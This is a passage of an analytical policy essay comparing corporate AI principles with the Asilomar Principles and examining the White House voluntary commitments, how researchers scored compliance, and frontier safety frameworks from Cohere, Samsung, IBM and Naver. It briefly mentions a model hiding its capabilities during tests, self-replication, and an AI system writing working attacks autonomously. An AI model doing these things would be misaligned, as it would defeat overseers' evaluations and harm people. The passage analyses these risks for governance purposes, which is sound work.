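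The 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate for companies. The researchers classed 47% as short-term, 52% as both short- and long-term, and 2% as long-term only. They linked companies with the short-term group (33%), governments with the mixed group (28%), and academic institutions (66%) and nonprofits (33%) with the long-term group. These percentages only make sense as shares of each group, because the long-term share, given elsewhere as 1.5%, is three documents, and two from academic institutions and one from a nonprofit would produce the 66% and 33%.

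On this reading, no company wrote a document devoted to long-term problems. Companies wrote about 31 of the 94 short-term documents. That is about 65% of the 48 company documents, compared with 41% (63 of 152) for everyone else. The remaining 17 or so company documents are in the mixed group, but they don't necessarily mention superintelligence, because a document could qualify for that group by discussing lost jobs, environmental damage or the need for better schools.

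Hagendorff (2019), in the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, made the strongest claim, that none of the guidelines he reviewed discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats". This is wrong, because the sample included the OpenAI Charter and the Asilomar Principles, which refer to both existential risks and superintelligence. Hagendorff ignored passing mentions in longer documents, but not in texts short enough to consist only of brief statements, as the Asilomar list does. The published version drops the reference to existential threats but repeats the claim that the guidelines do not discuss AGI.

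Hagendorff suspected that computer scientists had written most of the guidelines and did not take the subject seriously. He wrote that people without technical experience in AI were more likely to fear superintelligence, and that "real" experts considered strong AI rather absurd. That claim fits badly with the Asilomar Principles, which more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers had signed, and with the published version of his own paper, where he acknowledges that significant parts of the AI community consider AGI and its dangers a likely scenario. His suspicion may well be right about the four company documents in his sample, but his general claim about experts is not good evidence for it.

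### Racing and self-improvement

One of Hagendorff's codes has "AI arms race" in its name, and he applied it to eight of the 22 guidelines. But the code also covers military AI and dual use (technology with both civilian and harmful or military uses), so it is a poor measure of whether a company addressed commercial racing. In the preprint's table, he marked Google's principles as covering the issue, most likely because Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, a promise it removed in 2025. He did not mark the OpenAI Charter, even though it promises to assist a safer rival.

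Zeng and colleagues instead treated Asilomar's principle 5, race avoidance, as a form of collaboration. Companies in their sample mentioned collaboration relatively often, which could suggest that they had kept the principle. But the keywords for this topic were "collaboration", "partnership", "cooperation" and "dialogue", so a software firm that praised its partnerships with clients would count. Zeng and colleagues suspected that companies like to mention collaboration because they benefit from it.

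The same researchers noticed that the words in these clauses are easy to misread. The principles of UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, list "race" alongside gender and sexual orientation. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asks its own members to practise "self-improvement", while the Asilomar Principles call for caution about self-improvement in machines. Neither the union's passage nor the society's is about the hazards in Asilomar principles 5 and 22.

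A company far from the frontier has a better excuse for dropping some clauses than others. If it only uses other firms' models, it has little reason to promise anything about superintelligence, and until recently it had no system to which principle 22 could apply. But principle 5 applies to any team developing AI. Hagendorff lists rushing immature AI products to market among the ordinary misuses of the technology, and argues that in business "speed is everything in many cases". A maker of medical or banking software can skip tests to beat a competitor even if it is far from the frontier.

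He also argues that talk of a race does damage, whether or not the race is real, because developers who see one another as opponents are less likely to take precautions or share what they learn. This applies to companies of any size. The surveys cannot show how many companies promised to cooperate on safety, because none of them counted such promises separately from general statements about partnership or safety.

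### SAP, IBM and other individual companies

The company documents in the surveys come from many industries. Jobin and colleagues included documents from the telecoms companies Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, the electronics and entertainment group Sony, the Finnish bank OP, and Unity, which makes software for building video games. For a few companies, the surveys give enough detail to compare their principles with particular parts of the Asilomar list.

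SAP, a German business software company, published its principles in 2018. Zeng and colleagues ranked them tenth of 27 documents by number of keywords, but joint fourteenth by number of topics. SAP wrote at length about collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety, but apparently nothing about AGI, accountability or sharing the benefits of AI. Principle 23 combines superintelligence with benefits for all humanity, and SAP seems to have kept neither, so the clause counts as dropped. SAP may have kept part of principle 5, since it discussed both collaboration and safety, but this would count as a paraphrase only if the text committed SAP to working with other developers so that nobody skimps on safety.

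IBM's *Principles for the Cognitive Era* (2017) predicts that "cognitive systems will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". Zeng and colleagues quote this line as an example of a company's distinctive view. IBM therefore emphasized AI that augments human intelligence. The Asilomar Principles, from the same year and signed by two IBM researchers, Banavar and Rossi, advise against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI (Principle 19). The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a system could outperform people at everything without being conscious. But IBM ruled out "independent agency" with some confidence, and that is close to what people fear in a superintelligent system.

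IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reframes value alignment, the Asilomar principle that Rossi had commented on in 2017. It tells designers to align AI with the "norms and values of your user group", in a passage that Corrêa and colleagues single out. The document keeps the words "align" and "values", but the values are now those of the product's users. This is sensible advice for a company that builds an AI tool for accountants, who have professional norms that the tool should respect. But it doesn't help when a system serves its users well and harms other people, and preventing that harm is a large part of the reason for asking that AI align with human values generally.

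Some companies also changed who owes the duty. Corrêa and colleagues note that Sage, a British maker of accounting software, extended accountability to algorithms "themselves", while most documents assigned it to developers. Tieto, a Finnish IT services company, wrote that its AI systems can "be explained and explain itself", which gives part of the duty to the system. A duty that passes from people to software is probably weaker, since nobody can penalise an algorithm. Neither passage is a version of the three clauses, but both show how a company can keep a familiar principle while no longer making a person responsible for carrying it out.

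Keeping the original wording might not have changed much in practice. Hagendorff describes an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers gave them 11 scenarios that required ethical decisions about matters such as collecting user data or reporting a problem, and showed some of them the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Those who saw the code did not answer significantly differently from those who did not. The experiment tested only a single reading of a general code, so a company that trains its staff on its principles and enforces them could do better. But the result is a reason to doubt that a sentence on a website by itself affects engineers' decisions.

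### The IEEE drafts and the Beijing AI Principles

Industry was also involved in documents that no single company controlled. IEEE, which describes itself as the world's largest technical professional organisation, included a chapter on the safety and beneficence of AGI and artificial superintelligence in the 2016 first draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, and kept it in the second draft. Two people from GoodAI, a Czech company that works on general AI, and a partner at the accounting firm EY were among those who commented on the second draft.

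The 2019 edition has no such chapter. Instead, the opening of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* lists warnings about privacy, discrimination, lost skills, economic harm and the security of infrastructure, and ends with "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being". That last warning still concerns the long term, but the hazard is now a general decline in well-being rather than a machine that people cannot control. By Hagendorff's count, the text grew from 40,915 words in the first draft to 108,092 in the 2019 edition, so lack of space does not explain the omission. He also marked the 2016 draft, but not the 2019 edition, as covering military uses and arms races. The editors seem to have removed the most contentious subjects as they turned a discussion draft into a reference work, although their reasons cannot be inferred from a missing chapter alone.

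By contrast, the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2019, call for continuing research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and for cooperation across organisations and regions to avoid a harmful AI race. China's Ministry of Science and Technology backs the principles, and Hagendorff classified them as a joint product of science, government and industry. In December 2018, Zeng and colleagues had recommended that future principles include long-term strategic planning for AGI and superintelligence. Yi Zeng then helped draft the Beijing text, which probably explains the resemblance.

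Of the three subjects compared here, the Beijing text keeps superintelligence and racing but changes the Asilomar commitments on both, and it drops self-improvement. Asilomar's Principle 23 limits whom superintelligence may serve, whereas the Beijing text calls for research into its risks, so the clause is reframed. The passage on racing is closer to the original because it still relies on cooperation. However, it concerns the governance of AI in general and does not oblige development teams to maintain safety standards, so a strict coder would mark it as reframed too.

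The Asilomar principles are 766 words long, shorter than Google's 2018 principles. Scientists, officials and companies could evidently agree on a brief document that addressed superintelligence seriously. Many organisations also met at Asilomar, whereas Schiff and colleagues found that a single organisation or small committee wrote about three-quarters of company documents in a closed process.

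## What changed when the White House commitments were extended to more companies?

Companies did not sign the Asilomar Principles as organizations, but in 2023 the US government obtained their signatures on a set of voluntary AI commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Most of the September group were further from the frontier of AI development than the first seven. Adobe, for example, makes design software, and Palantir sells data platforms to governments and businesses. The September group also signed a slightly different text.

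### The edits between July and September

The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and its September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contain the same eight commitments in mostly identical wording. Signatories promise to red-team their models, which means having testers try to make them do harm. They also promise to share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other four commitments are to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

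| Passage | July 2023 | September 2023 | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those beyond the industry frontier | Those beyond the signatory's own best model | Wider for companies behind the frontier |
| Red-teaming topics | Significant attention to all five | The same, but only where relevant | Narrower, and the company judges relevance |
| Roles | Nothing | Responsibilities differ by role | A company can argue that a duty belongs to someone else |
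| Contracts | Nothing | Testing and information sharing should respect contracts | A company's own contracts can limit what it does |
| Self-replication | One of the five topics | Same words | Unchanged, apart from the new relevance condition |

The scope matters most, because it decides which models trigger the duties. The July text covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. The September text covers models overall more powerful than the company's own best, so it adds those that surpass the company's best without surpassing the industry frontier. A company like Adobe could have signed the July text and released better models for years without any of them being covered.

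For a company at the frontier, its own best model is about as powerful as the industry's best, so the edit changes little, with one exception. The July examples are all released models, whereas the September scope refers to the best model a company has "produced". A developer with a stronger model in-house could therefore release one more powerful than anything on the market, and the September scope would not cover it. For a company that trains no models, neither scope covers anything. But the scope limits only the passages about particular models, so such a company still has the more general duties, such as research on risks to society.

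The other edits mostly loosen the duties. In July, companies agreed to give "significant attention" in their red-teaming to five topics: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the effects of tool use and of interaction with other systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The September text adds "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier is reasonable for an image generator, which has no obvious way to copy itself to another computer. But with a general-purpose model, a company may have to test whether the model can copy itself before it knows whether the topic is relevant. The "use case" is also whatever the company intends, and customers may use the model for something else.

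The new sentence on roles states that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" and that companies should manage risks according to what each system can do. It doesn't remove any duty by itself, but a company that builds on someone else's model could cite it as a reason to leave the testing to that model's developer. The text doesn't require the two companies to agree on who does what.

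The reference to contracts appears twice, each time beside privacy laws and regulations. A business software firm that holds its customers' data under confidentiality terms would have reason to want this reference. Unlike laws, contracts are partly a company's own choice, so a signatory could agree to terms that prevent it from sharing a safety problem without breaking the commitment.

The July document also has a preamble, missing from the September document, that describes the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations. The omission probably reflects a change of format more than policy, because the White House fact sheet of 12 September calls the commitments a "bridge to government action". The fact sheet leaves out the new qualifiers and says only that the eight companies commit to internal and external testing of their systems before release. A journalist who relied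 on it would have thought the new companies had made the same promise as OpenAI.

### Self-replication, racing and superintelligence

The September item on self-replication is verbatim from July with a changed trigger. Both texts list "The capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". Compared with Asilomar's principle 22, both versions count as reframed because they leave out self-improvement and commit companies to testing for copying instead of strictly controlling it. A company whose model copies itself could fulfill the item by finding and reporting this. Unlike principle 22, however, the item names the companies as responsible, and it applies to general-purpose models that nobody designed to replicate.

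The commitment on information sharing is the closest match for principle 5, on cooperating to avoid cutting corners. Companies promise to set up or join a forum where they can "develop, advance, and adopt shared standards" for frontier AI safety. The commitment includes nothing about competition or the temptation to skip tests, so it is a borderline paraphrase of the principle. Superintelligence appears in neither version of the commitments, so the September edits did not remove it, and companies that signed either version made no promise about it.

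### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

EPIC, a US privacy group, said in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* that the announcement gave no method for holding companies to their commitments. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what the 16 signatories had done in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording and gave a company a point for each one it met. They counted only evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not press reports or leaks. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

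Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreeing on 75.6% of them, and the whole team then discussed and settled the disagreements. If both researchers awarded points at the final rate of 53%, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51. Discussion probably improved the final scores, but differences of a point or two between companies mean little.

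The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues thought the July group more likely scored higher because its business practices fit the commitments better than because it had more time to publish, since both groups had had over 15 months.

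The score for Inflection, a start-up that signed in July, supports that explanation. It was 36.7%, well below the September average. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. Distance from the frontier seems to predict the scores better than the signing date. However, part of the gap comes from the scoring method, because Forum membership alone earned a company up to two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that shares information about risks.

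These two points bear on the race clause because both are about cooperation. All 16 signatories belonged to a forum on safety standards, since they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But public evidence showed that only seven belonged to a forum that shared sensitive information about risks. IBM and Salesforce earned a point for sharing information with other companies through a different group, the AI Alliance, while Adobe and Palantir did not.

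### What four ordinary companies disclosed about red-teaming

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming that covers all five topics. Adobe, IBM, Palantir and Salesforce earned none of the three red-teaming points, but the appendix notes show that their situations differed.

| Company | System scored | Public evidence on red-teaming | Why it earned no point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3, an image generator | Internal red-teaming and attempts to break into the system; a reward scheme for outside researchers | Topics unclear; a reward scheme is not organised external red-teaming |
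| IBM | Granite 3.0, a language model | Staff volunteers, an outside firm, and evaluations of many risks | No evidence that the tests covered the full list; few details of the outside firm's work |
| Palantir | AIP, a platform for using AI models | None found | Nothing to assess |
| Salesforce | XGen, a language model | 19 internal exercises and two external ones | Topics and structure unclear |

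IBM and Salesforce clearly did some testing, but they did not publish evidence that it covered matters such as national security. The researchers found nothing from Adobe, Palantir or Salesforce on coverage of the full list. By contrast, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned a point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. This probably took no more effort than IBM's contract with an outside firm.

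Distance from the frontier does not fully explain the missing topics either, because some of the companies best equipped to test for self-replication appear to have left it out. Self-replication is the closest of the five topics to principle 22, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon or Meta tested for it, and Microsoft's published testing framework omitted it. Google did not get the point because its report on its Gemini models did not cover tool use. Anthropic did get the point, although the explanation in the appendix lists only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. Another entry credits Anthropic with publishing tests of "autonomous replication", so the score is probably right.

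The September signatories were also scored against a stricter standard than the one they had signed. The indicator for coverage omits the condition "where relevant" from the list, and a company needed full coverage to earn the point. Adobe could reasonably have decided that self-replication was irrelevant to Firefly and still have kept its promise. But it would have had to show that it had tested for bias, which is plainly relevant to an image generator. A zero in this row means that the researchers found no public evidence of testing on all five topics, not that Adobe broke its commitment.

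The July signatories have a similar complaint. The text they signed covers only models beyond the industry frontier, but the researchers scored each company's flagship model even if it was not beyond the frontier at release.

### Points for duties that do not apply

The commitment on labelling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92.2%. Half of the companies earned full marks because their flagship models produced no audio or images to label. Those marks are defensible, since a company with nothing to label cannot break the promise, but they are not evidence of how it behaves. Among the eight companies whose models did produce audio or images, the average was about 84%. Apple received zero because it had announced labels for generated images but had not shown that they existed.

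The default points for labelling helped the September group more. Six of its eight members (Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI) got all four points by default, compared with two of the seven July signatories (Anthropic and Inflection). Without the four labelling indicators, the July average falls from 69% to 64% and the September average from 45% to 37%, so the gap grows from about 24 percentage points to 28.

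The same problem explains an inconsistency in the paper. According to the abstract, the average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and Palantir was one of 11 companies that scored zero. In the results, the average is 22.9%. The higher average depends on giving Palantir full marks by default because it did not appear to develop frontier models. Without those three points, the average is 16.7%, and Palantir's overall score falls from the 46.7% in the figure and appendix to the 36.7% in the main text.

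Scale AI's score also varies. It is 40% in the figure, which includes a point for sharing information with other companies, and 36.7% in the appendix, which does not. The September average of 44.6% matches the higher scores for both companies. With the lower scores it would be 42.9%, so the comparison with July holds either way. The overall average is 53.3% in the results, 54% in the abstract of the published conference paper, and 52% in another abstract of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

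Neither treatment of Palantir is clearly right. Full marks suggest that it has excellent security for something it may not have, and zero suggests that it neglected a duty. "Not applicable" would be more informative than either score. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for specific companies or roles.

### Why missing disclosure is not proof of inaction

A company that keeps its promises may have good reasons for saying little about it, since a detailed account of how it protects model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. But in both White House texts, the first commitment also includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures in those public reports. Silence about red-teaming is therefore more concerning than silence about weight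 security, at least when a company has released a model within scope.

Searches also miss documents. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories about their progress and told Inflection that it had found no materials on the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues had found an Inflection document about them.

The companies' answers fill some gaps. In Amazon's reply, Ellen Schrantz (2025) described in-house testing and outside expertise on weapons risks and model deception. Stability AI wrote that it had started an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024. It had earned no point for one because its public documents did not distinguish internal from external testing. Inflection, which had scored zero for protecting model weights, wrote that it encrypted them and restricted access to staff who had passed extra background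 checks.

These are the companies' own claims, and nobody seems to have checked them. The Brennan Center accepted companies' replies in good faith and did not independently verify them for *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), according to its appendix. That analysis covers a separate agreement on AI and elections, which many of the same companies had signed. The replies on the White House commitments are therefore better evidence of how companies understood their promises than of whether they kept them.

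### How companies described their compliance

Palantir's answer is the most revealing because it shows how a company far from the frontier understood the commitments. Courtney Bowman, its director of privacy and civil liberties, wrote that Palantir's business did not focus on foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on), "which the majority of these commitments were structured to address". Palantir had instead tried to follow the "spirit" of the commitments by providing software that helps customers use AI responsibly.

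Palantir's reply then goes through the commitments one by one. On red-teaming, Bowman wrote that the company was "expanding the lens" to a broader range of testing, and attached a paper on how to evaluate systems built on language models. One example in the paper is a tool that summarises medical records when nurses change shifts. The main hazard is a confident but false statement about a patient. Nurses check each summary, and the software verifies that the passages it cites appear in the record. The paper recommends red-teaming with subject experts as one of many methods for checking a particular product.

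Under the coding scheme, this is a reframing, since the heading is still red-teaming but the hazard is now error in a customer's workflow. Testing for such errors may well be the most useful testing Palantir could do, because a hospital is in more danger from a summary tool that invents a medication than from one that copies itself. More generally, whether companies should adapt commitments in this way depends on whether someone else tests the underlying model, and Palantir does not say who does in its answer on red-teaming.

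Palantir's answer on labelling used "provenance" in a different sense from the White House texts. In those texts, the word means information that shows whether AI made an image or recording. Palantir said its systems had long tracked the provenance of data, meaning where the data in a customer's system came from. The two meanings are related, and Palantir added that it was exploring ways to detect AI content. But the public can't use a record of where a customer's data came from to tell whether a video is fake.

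Palantir also cited its scheme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. The scheme began in 2019, four years before the commitments, so they did not cause it, even though it could satisfy one of them. Salesforce made a similar claim about its own scheme. Wang and colleagues gave neither company a point because they found no evidence that either scheme covered AI systems.

Stability AI, which makes image generators, wrote mainly about labels for generated content and two serious dangers of its products, child abuse imagery and election deception. That emphasis suits what it makes. The frontier developers' replies were closer to the original list. Google mentioned research on "self-proliferation", and OpenAI described work with other developers on a confidential way to report dangerous capabilities, including self-replication. Neither Stability AI nor Inflection mentioned the subject.

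IBM made its view of extreme risks clearer after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. In FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, a spokesperson said IBM wanted protections without burdens such as mandatory outside audits or "discussions of existential risk that aren't grounded in science or reality". IBM had signed a text that lists self-replication among the topics for red-teaming. The statement suggests that IBM did not regard its signature as agreement with the fears behind that item, though the two positions don't strictly conflict, because testing for self-replication is one way to ground such a discussion in science.

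### The commitments in 2026

FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under Trump. Inflection, Nvidia and Scale AI said or implied they would. Salesforce replied with a general statement about AI agents and trust, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues write that the voluntary commitments "were not undone".

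In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* reported that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its site. Co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. Wang and colleagues had singled out Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments as a good example because it matched each promise with what the company had done. In the July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic links its work on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting to other agreements, including the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but not to the White House ones.

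The commitments are probably still formally in force, though largely inactive. The US government keeps both texts on an archived website labelled as historical material, and there is no sign that any official monitors them. Neither text has an expiry date, but companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The texts do not specify who decides when that has happened. California's SB 53, for which Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework, regulates frontier developers and covers only some of the same issues. If such a law did count as a replacement, it is unclear whether the commitments would end for every signatory or only for the companies the law regulates.

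## What did companies publish when asked for a plan against severe risks?

Under the White House commitments, a company could find a danger in testing, report it and still release the model. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also include a promise to hold back models that are too dangerous. Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do if they are too high. The documents they published range from lists of dangerous capabilities to a five-page guide to AI in consumer electronics.

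### What the Seoul commitments require

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reprinted by AGORA, 2024), companies agreed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It also has to monitor how close its models are to the thresholds, and may continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below them. If nothing can keep the risk that low, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

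This is firmer than Asilomar's principle 22 on self-improving AI, which doesn't require anyone to stop. However, the Seoul text lets each company choose which hazards to address. It doesn't define "severe" or mention superintelligence, racing or self-improvement. It repeats most of the White House promises but omits self-replication, which was on the White House list of red-teaming topics. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* described the commitments as a promise not to develop AI that humans cannot control unless companies can mitigate the risks, but the text doesn't refer to human control either. So a company is bound by a clause on self-improving AI only if it writes one into its own framework.

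The commitments also cover only frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company well behind the frontier could argue that none of its models are covered. But it promised a framework by a certain date, and it can write one before it has a model that the commitments cover.

### Who signed

The British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. Comparing the first 16 names with the 20 in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, shows which ones they were.

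| Distance from the frontier when signing | First 16 signatories | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | None |
| Developers of smaller or specialised models | Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
| Users of other companies' models | None | None |

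Some of these placements are debatable. The first row consists of xAI and the six White House signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft are borderline because they also rely heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) were not far behind the leaders. It is clearer that no company that only uses other companies' models signed, so the frameworks can't show what a bank or a retailer would write if asked for a plan against severe risks.

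The day after the commitments were announced, 14 companies signed a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge. According to The Korea Times, it covers responsible AI development and sharing the benefits of AI. The companies agreed to watermark AI-generated content, help develop international standards and share good practice on safety frameworks. The newspaper mentions no thresholds in the pledge and no promise to stop. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung signed both the commitments and the pledge. Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom signed only the pledge. It was probably easier than the commitments for a phone network or a maker of design software to accept.

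### Cohere's framework

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, published its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. Cohere first identifies risks by looking at what language models do well and at the known flaws in how they work, and focuses on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring". Some of these come from malicious use, such as generating malware, and others from ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that hurts someone. Cohere also checks public lists of security weaknesses for any that attackers could use against its own systems.

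Cohere then rates the likelihood and severity of possible harms in the places where its customers use the models:

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory output | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Prompting a writing assistant for stories | Low | Very high |
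| Malware | Prompting a model for code to use in a crime | Low | High to very high |

The two low ratings depend on the controls that employers usually place on staff. Cohere acknowledges that the same model would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot. The method is sensible for harms like these. An employer that uses a biased model to summarise thousands of CVs can discriminate without meaning to, and a plan limited to weapons and cyberattacks would not cover this.

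Cohere then tries to reduce the risks by cleaning its training data, restricting access to unreleased model weights and hiring outside firms to try to break into its software before significant releases. Customers can choose a stricter or looser "Safety Mode". Cohere also tries to stop its models from refusing harmless requests, partly because a model that refused to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones would be discriminating.

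Cohere departs from the Seoul text in how it decides whether a model is safe enough to launch. It describes how other developers set thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy, self-replication and "autonomous research", which is close to self-improvement. But it limits its own approach to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Instead of a danger threshold, Cohere uses a "bright line" that requires tests to show "no significant regressions" compared with models it has already launched. The chief scientist makes the final decision.

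Software engineers routinely use regression tests, running the same tests on each new version and fixing whatever has become worse. This helps stop quality from slipping, but it compares a model with its predecessors rather than with a level of harm. Suppose Cohere's current model and its next one both write working malware in 1% of attempts to make them do so. There is no regression, even if the new malware can break into systems that the old malware could not. And if Cohere doesn't test for self-replication, a model that gains the ability will pass.

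Cohere's response to the Seoul commitment counts as reframing under the coding scheme, because the company kept the form of a frontier framework but applied it to different hazards. Unusually, Cohere also said what it was setting aside and why.

### Cohere's reasons and the case for planning ahead

One reason Cohere gave was that studies of catastrophic capabilities often lack clear theories of how harm would occur or well-developed methods for measuring it. Researchers studying biological weapons, for instance, tended to test whether a model provides dangerous information, without following the later steps to a weapon or comparing the model with an internet search. The other reason was that Cohere's customers want protection against data leaks and harmful output and have to satisfy regulators in fields such as finance and healthcare. In the framework, Cohere says that considering long-term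 risks is important and that it wants better methods for assessing them. Cohere (2025) was blunter in the announcement, writing that "We are not focused on speculative risks".

The criticism of the research had some merit in early 2025, but weak evidence of danger did not show that the models were safe, and there was already some evidence of risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

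A more general reply is that a plan for severe risks has to exist before anyone observes them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that industries such as aviation learned gradually from accidents, and they give several reasons why AI developers may be unable to do the same. Some harms could be global or irreversible, leaving no second attempt. Capabilities can improve faster than safeguards. A model might hide what it can do during tests, and competition may push developers to put speed before safety. If the first reason alone is right, a company that waits to observe a severe risk before planning for it is relying on the first incident being small.

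A company behind the frontier could make a better argument than Cohere did: other companies' models will probably show the danger first, so it can wait for that warning. This only works if the company decides in advance what would count as a warning. For example, it could promise to test for self-replication once its models match a frontier model that could do it. Cohere's framework has no such trigger. METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier AI", so it is plausible that companies in this position could have a plan.

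Cohere's approach also depends on seeing what goes wrong, but when customers run its models on their own computers, Cohere has no access to their data and leaves the monitoring to them.

Some of the risks have since become observable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. By Cohere's standard, autonomous hacking is now a known risk, though that doesn't mean Cohere's models can do it.

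### Samsung and IBM

Samsung published a five-page *AI Safety Framework* covering on-device AI, meaning models that run on products such as phones and televisions rather than in a data centre. Samsung checks the quality and privacy of its data, then tests each model for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability. A red team looks for security weaknesses in an isolated test environment. If it finds any, the developers can retrain the model or choose a safer one, and Samsung tests again.

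Samsung's framework has no threshold for severe risk and no condition under which the company would stop developing a model. That is less worrying for a small model on a phone, which is unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. But Samsung sets the framework's scope, and the framework doesn't cover what would happen if the company trained a much larger model.

The British and South Korean governments list Samsung among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but Samsung's *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a page last updated in June 2026, doesn't mention those commitments. It says Samsung joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge and fulfilled it, partly by announcing its AI Safety Framework. Samsung may have confused the two promises, since it made both in the same week. Still, the framework is a reasonable response to the pledge as the Korean press reported it, and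 clearly falls short of the commitments.

IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale*, published on 7 February 2025, does name the commitments. It gives "more details" of the company's existing governance and describes it as aligned with the commitments' "core objectives". The company points to its ethics principles, its data management and a guide to its Granite models from October 2024. The guide has four steps: preparing data, training the model, testing it for vulnerabilities, and improving it with feedback. Most of the other items are partnerships and tools that IBM had started or released earlier, such as the AI Alliance, which it co-founded with Meta in 2023.

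IBM's statement does not list severe risks, set thresholds or promise to halt. METR therefore lists IBM, like Samsung, separately from the companies with frameworks. IBM's answer fits its view of AI as "a tool that performs according to how it is developed, trained, tuned, and used". If that is true, good governance of data and training addresses most of what can go wrong. The frontier developers' frameworks, by contrast, are based on the possibility that a model will have dangerous abilities its developers did not plan.

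### Naver, G42 and Nvidia

Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, took loss of control more seriously at first. Its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), dated a month after the summit, defines this risk as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver planned to evaluate frontier AI every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold, and suggested using computing power as an indicator of capability.

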